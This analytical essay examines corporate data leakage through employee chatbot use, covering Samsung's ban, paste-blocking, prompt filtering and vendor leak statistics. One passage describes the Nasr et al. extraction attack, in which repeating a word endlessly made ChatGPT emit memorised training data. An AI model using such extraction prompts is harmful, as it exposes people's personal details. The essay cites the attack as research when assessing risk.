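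Sam Evans, the chief information security officer of the investment software company Clearwater Analytics, instead restricts what people can do with a tool. He told VentureBeat that in October 2023 he told his board he didn't know how to let staff use ChatGPT without the risk that someone would paste in customer data or source code. In April 2024 the company began installing Island, a product that controls what people can do in a web browser, starting with about 200 people. Employees can now ask questions on AI services Clearwater hasn't licensed, but they can't paste data into them or upload files.

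Evans's rule blocks pasting, so it would probably have stopped all three Samsung employees, who were unlikely to retype a program or a transcript. It also blocks harmless documents, so Clearwater needs licensed tools for tasks that involve real files.

Patricia Titus, who has led security at companies including Booking Holdings and Freddie Mac, said in the ClearTech Loop podcast *AI Security* that companies need approval routes that are "genuinely easier than going rogue". She called this a tall order because security teams normally add stopping points to assess new tools. Like Schulman, she wants companies to find out what people are using first, and she does not believe a written policy will control it.

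Easy access to an approved AI tool gives employees less reason to use a personal account, and an enterprise contract can forbid the provider from training on their prompts. But the company still has to decide what employees may send. The Samsung employees had approved access in 2023 and used it to send material the company wanted to keep internal.

Training is supposed to deal with that. The security company Tenable advises employers to prioritize education over punishment, arguing that people comply more readily when they understand the possible harm. Samsung's notice in March 2023 did not prevent the leaks, but a short notice is a poor test of whether training works. Tenable also suggests teaching staff that "prompts become training data", which is false for an account whose contract rules this out. Employees who learn that the warning doesn't apply to their account may take the next one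 less seriously.

The Korean-language article *삼성, AI 대전환 시동…사장단 전체 'AI 집중교육'* (장, 2026) reports that Samsung planned to train its whole workforce in AI by the end of 2026. It describes sessions that teach senior managers to use AI in their work. This training should help adoption, but employees who use ChatGPT well still need to know which files to keep out of it.

Schulman recommends letting employees use AI tools and having software check each prompt before it is sent. He told GlobalDots that companies need "enabling technology" that doesn't spoil the user's experience. His best argument is that a filter acts at the moment of the mistake, when an employee may have forgotten both the policy and the training. The filter can also cover unapproved tools if it can read their traffic.

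A company can combine enterprise accounts, staff training and prompt filtering, and Schulman would presumably approve. He and Kwak disagree mainly about material that would do serious damage if a filter missed it. Kwak keeps outside AI away from that work, while Schulman's approach relies more on software to catch the material.

### Whether a ban can last

Opponents of bans often argue that employees will get round them. Vineet Arora, chief technology officer of the technology company WinWire, told VentureBeat that "total bans often drive AI use underground". Cloudflare points out that employees can use personal devices, other networks or VPN software, which can carry traffic past the company's firewall.

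These are good objections to relying on a ban alone, but most of them also apply to filters, which can't read what someone types on a personal phone either. Fewer people will use their phones to get around a filter, though, because they can still use ChatGPT at work for most tasks. If the filter often blocks harmless prompts, they will again have a reason to use their phones.

Samsung's experience only partly supports Schulman's claim that blocking isn't sustainable. The company did end its ban, and its leaders said they did so to compete and work faster, which fits his point about productivity. But Samsung had called the ban temporary from the start, and it lasted about three years at one of the world's largest technology companies. The 2026 announcements did not include employees evading the ban among the reasons for ending it.

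By then, Samsung could buy business accounts with access controls and contract terms that did not exist for ChatGPT when the leaks happened. It was also working with OpenAI to supply memory chips. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, told Song that companies were accepting the security risk because they thought the benefits were so large. He expected them to begin with less sensitive work or to use encryption, access controls and private environments.

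Prompt filtering may have played a part, but there is more public evidence for the role of enterprise terms and competitive pressure. Unlike many companies, Samsung could also build an AI platform for its staff while it waited. Employees have a much stronger reason to ignore a ChatGPT ban when their employer offers no alternative.

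## How much sensitive data leaks and what harm follows

Schulman told GlobalDots that employees enter information they shouldn't in 13% of cases, which is his main figure for the size of the problem. It comes from a study that Lasso (2025) published in April 2025, based on prompts employees sent to AI chatbots between December 2023 and February 2025. A competitor of Lasso that counts sensitive prompts has reported lower rates, and there are few public cases in which pasted data is known to have harmed anyone.

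### Lasso's 13%

Lasso describes these prompts in its headline as containing sensitive organisational data, but in the text as carrying "security or compliance risks", which is a wider group. It lists five categories and singles out a more serious part of the first three. The last column below shows how common that part would be if the category percentages refer to all prompts.

| Category | Share of prompts | More serious part | Share of all prompts |
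|---|---|---|---|
| Code and access tokens | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Network information | 5% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Personal and payment data | 1.4% | 11.2% | 0.16% |
| Violent, explicit or hateful content | 0.2% | not given | |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | 0.3% | not given | |
| Total | 10.9% | | about 3.3% |

The categories add up to 10.9%, not 13%. Rounding is too small to explain the gap, and counting a prompt in two categories would raise the sum, so Lasso probably left out at least one category. The last two categories aren't leaks, so the listed leaks come to 10.4%. When Schulman spoke to GlobalDots, he introduced the 13% as a figure about employees but then included attacks on models in it.

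The 3.3% depends on how one reads Lasso's post. Lasso wrote that 30% of the prompts in the code category included credentials, secrets or proprietary code, so the other 70% apparently contained none. Its wording on personal data, "11.2% of prompts containing personal data were flagged", is less clear. If the 1.4% covers every prompt with personal data, Lasso flagged very few. If the 1.4% is what Lasso flagged, then 12.5% of all prompts contained personal data and the more serious total rises from 3.3% to 4.5%.

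Network information, the largest category, includes internal web addresses and the numerical addresses of devices. An attacker who obtained the prompt could use some of these to map the company's systems. Others, such as 192.168.1.1, reveal almost nothing about a particular company because so many routers use them.

Lasso doesn't give the number of prompts or companies, the industries covered, or the error rate of its detectors. If the detectors caught every risky prompt but wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, false alarms would make up about a third of the 13%. Companies that use Lasso's software may also not be typical. NHI Mgmt Group's *13% of GenAI prompts expose sensitive data to enterprise risk* dates Lasso's post to March 2026, over a year after the data ends, which can make the figure look newer than it is.

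Schulman told GlobalDots that traffic to AI tools is "five times larger" than email traffic. He linked this to reports that Lasso prepares for customers, but the method seems to be unpublished. He could have meant messages, web requests or bytes, which would give different ratios. A coding assistant may send the same file dozens of times in an afternoon, which adds a lot of traffic without revealing anything new. Even if the claim is right, it is a measure of AI use and doesn't show how much of what employees send is confidential.

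### Rival counts of sensitive prompts

Harmonic Security, which sells browser software much like Lasso's, found that 8.5% of the prompts it analysed from the last quarter of 2024 posed a potential risk, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). Nearly half of those put customer data at risk, including billing and login details. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that Harmonic then sampled a million prompts from April to June 2025 and found sensitive information in 4.4% of them.

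Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) covers a larger Harmonic analysis of 22.4 million prompts from 2025. The article mentions 98,034 instances of sensitive data, which are probably the 17% of exposures that came through personal or free accounts. They can't be all the exposures, because 87% of them were in the free version of ChatGPT, while all versions of ChatGPT together accounted for only 71% of exposures. If the 17% explanation is right, there were about 577,000 exposures in total, or roughly 2.6 for every 100 prompts.

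Harmonic's rate fell from 8.5% to about 2.6%, but its samples differ and it may have changed its detectors, so the fall doesn't show that employees became more careful. Such a rate can vary this much even within one company's research. Lasso's 13% is higher than all three figures, perhaps partly because Lasso counts network addresses and Harmonic may not.

Harmonic's figures for files are much higher. Axios reports that 22% of 20,000 uploaded files contained sensitive information, and Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* reports 26.4% for the following quarter. According to SC Media, files made up 13.9% of exposures in the earlier study but 79.7% of those involving credit cards. These figures support Schulman's examples of uploaded résumés and salary spreadsheets better than the prompt rates do. A company that can't check everything should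 probably check uploads first.

Harmonic describes the companies it measured as "security-conscious enterprises" that use its monitoring product. Their staff may be better trained than most, which would lower the rate. But companies with a lot of confidential data also have more reason to buy monitoring, which would raise it.

Claremont Graduate University's *New Release* (2025) repeats figures from Zscaler, one of the older vendors that Schulman criticised. Zscaler counted 4.2 million data violations in AI applications during 2024 and 1.3 million US social security numbers "leaked to AI tools". The same notice says the data comes from incidents that were "actually blocked". If Zscaler's product stopped the social security numbers before they reached the AI tools, they didn't leak. The figures measure attempts, and they also serve as advertising for the product.

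Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* relies less on any one vendor's customers because almost a hundred organisations contribute data, though some of them sell DLP and Verizon itself sells security services. The report includes 858,440 DLP alerts about data going to generative AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data by a large margin, as in two of the three Samsung leaks, and 3.2% of the alerts involved research or technical documents. Verizon reserves the term "breach" for confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party, so an alert alone does not count as one. In discussing the alerts, Verizon does not state how many led to breaches.

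### How much of this is shadow AI

Verizon also found that 45% of employees used AI on their work devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. This includes approved tools, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the increase as a tripling of unapproved "shadow AI", and LayerX repeats that claim. Schulman also overstated unapproved use when he misquoted the Salesforce survey.

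Verizon provides a better guide to unapproved use. It found that 67% of AI users on work devices used accounts that didn't belong to their employer. LayerX reports a similar figure for its own customers, with 71.6% of access coming through such accounts. It also reports that 77% of employees paste data into AI prompts, but pasted text can be harmless.

Personal accounts play a much smaller part in Harmonic's data, making up only 17% of sensitive exposures in 2025. Most of the sensitive data did not go through personal or free accounts. Harmonic's customers may provide more business accounts, or employees may prefer to use their employer's account for confidential work.

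Schulman says companies discover dozens of tools they didn't know about, but that number can mislead in the same way. SecurityBrief UK reports that Harmonic examined 671 tools and found that six accounted for 92.6% of potential exposure. The rest are still worth finding, since an obscure tool may have worse security or no usable contract. But a company that finds all of them and neglects ChatGPT will miss most of the potential exposure.

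Goldman (2025), in *Everyone's using AI at work. Here's how companies can keep data safe*, reports that the data security company Varonis found employees using unsanctioned apps at nearly every company it studied. A company counts even if only one employee does this, so the finding doesn't show how common the practice is among workers. Goldman also quotes an executive at the software company Ivanti, who said nearly a third of people using generative AI at work hide it completely from management. Employers' surveys may therefore miss some of this use, which is a fair argument for the monitoring Schulman recommends.

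### What the breach-cost figures measure

The research firm Ponemon Institute conducts a yearly study of data breaches, which IBM (2026) sponsors and analyses. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43%, and breaches involving it cost an average of $5.39 million, $400,000 (8%) more than the average for all breaches in the study.

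The 43% may be a share of security incidents, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) says, or of organisations, since ComplexDiscovery also describes it as a share of the sample. Either way, the study includes only organisations that had a breach, so it can't show how likely shadow AI is to cause one. The 13% in IBM's 2025 edition is the share of breached organisations that had an incident involving an AI model or application, and is unrelated to Lasso's 13%.

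Companies with poor control over their staff's AI use may have poor security generally, which would make their breaches cost more whatever the cause, so the extra $400,000 can't be treated as the cost of a pasted prompt either. Ponemon also chose the sample by judgement and extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from accounts. ComplexDiscovery, which sets out these limits, adds that IBM sells the kinds of security product the findings favour.

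The study reports that 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, and 42% disrupted operations. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says more than one in five organisations reported paying a regulatory fine. The published summaries don't separate an employee who pasted a contract into a chatbot from an attacker who broke into an unapproved AI tool. A second Ponemon study, done for DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risks, has a similar problem. NetSec.news' *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* reports that it groups uploaded documents with AI notetakers, browsers and agents.

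### Whether a company can undo a prompt

How far a company can undo a prompt depends heavily on the type of account, though Schulman says undoing one is impossible. In late 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from free and Plus accounts unless the user opted out, but it didn't train on data from its business products by default. It normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Anthropic let users of its consumer accounts choose whether to allow training. It kept chats for up to five years if they agreed, and otherwise normally for 30 days after deletion. Its commercial terms ruled out training by default. Providers revise these terms often, so a company should check the current ones before relying on them.

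Human review of prompts gets less attention than their use in training, but it may be a more immediate concern for a confidential contract, because someone at the provider may read it. In 2025, Google warned users of its consumer Gemini app that reviewers saw some conversations, and that it could keep those for up to three years even if the user deleted them. Its terms for business Workspace accounts ruled out such review without the customer's permission.

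Deletion also has exceptions. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. Consumer users who deleted a chat while the order applied could not be sure it was gone, which supports Schulman's warning about losing control of data.

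His claim that nobody knows where the data will "pop" is weaker. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output passages memorised from its training data, including people's contact details. But that text came from the public internet, where much of it appeared many times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. A model is much less likely to memorise a salary list that one employee pastes once. Even if it did reproduce the list, a reader might not realise it was real.

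Schulman said that nobody can undo a prompt, but he also said that much depends on the contract, which weakens the first claim. He called good terms expensive, too. That may be true of special agreements under which the provider stores nothing, but in 2025 OpenAI sold a business version of ChatGPT for about $25 to $30 per user a month that, by default, did not use customers' data for training.

A company may also be able to undo the harm from a leak even when it can't undo the disclosure. It can replace a leaked password in minutes, making the copy in the chat history useless. Medical records and customers' home addresses stay sensitive for years, so Schulman's case for stopping prompts before they are sent is strongest for this kind of data.

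### Known cases of harm

Little harm from pasted data has been publicly documented. One of the clearer cases is from Australia, where the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority disclosed in October 2025 that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It held personal details, including some health information, of up to 3,000 people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. The case closely resembles Schulman's example of the office spreadsheet. The agency had to investigate and notify the people affected, but said it had no evidence that anyone else had obtained the data. There is also no public evidence that anyone else obtained the data in the Samsung case.

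Chats stored by providers are a more realistic source of harm than models repeating what users told them. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, containing chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported it. NHI Mgmt Group lists a hacker's claim to have leaked 34 million messages, including users' credentials, from OmniGPT, a service that gives access to several chatbots. OmniGPT has not confirmed the claim.

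Pasted data may do damage despite the lack of public cases. A company that loses a bid because a competitor saw its prices may never learn how the competitor got them, and if it does, it has little reason to announce it. Sending the data can also be a legal breach even if nobody misuses it. Still, millions of people have used chatbots at work since 2023, and if pasted prompts regularly led to major losses, there would probably be more documented examples by now.

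Other kinds of breach leave far more evidence. Verizon counted 22,625 confirmed breaches in its 2026 report. About 11% were due to employees' errors and misuse of their access, while 48% involved ransomware. Verizon concluded that organisations generally face "far more risk from External actors than from their own employees". Schulman's claim that the main threat is often internal may still be true of the incidents that Lasso sees in prompts.
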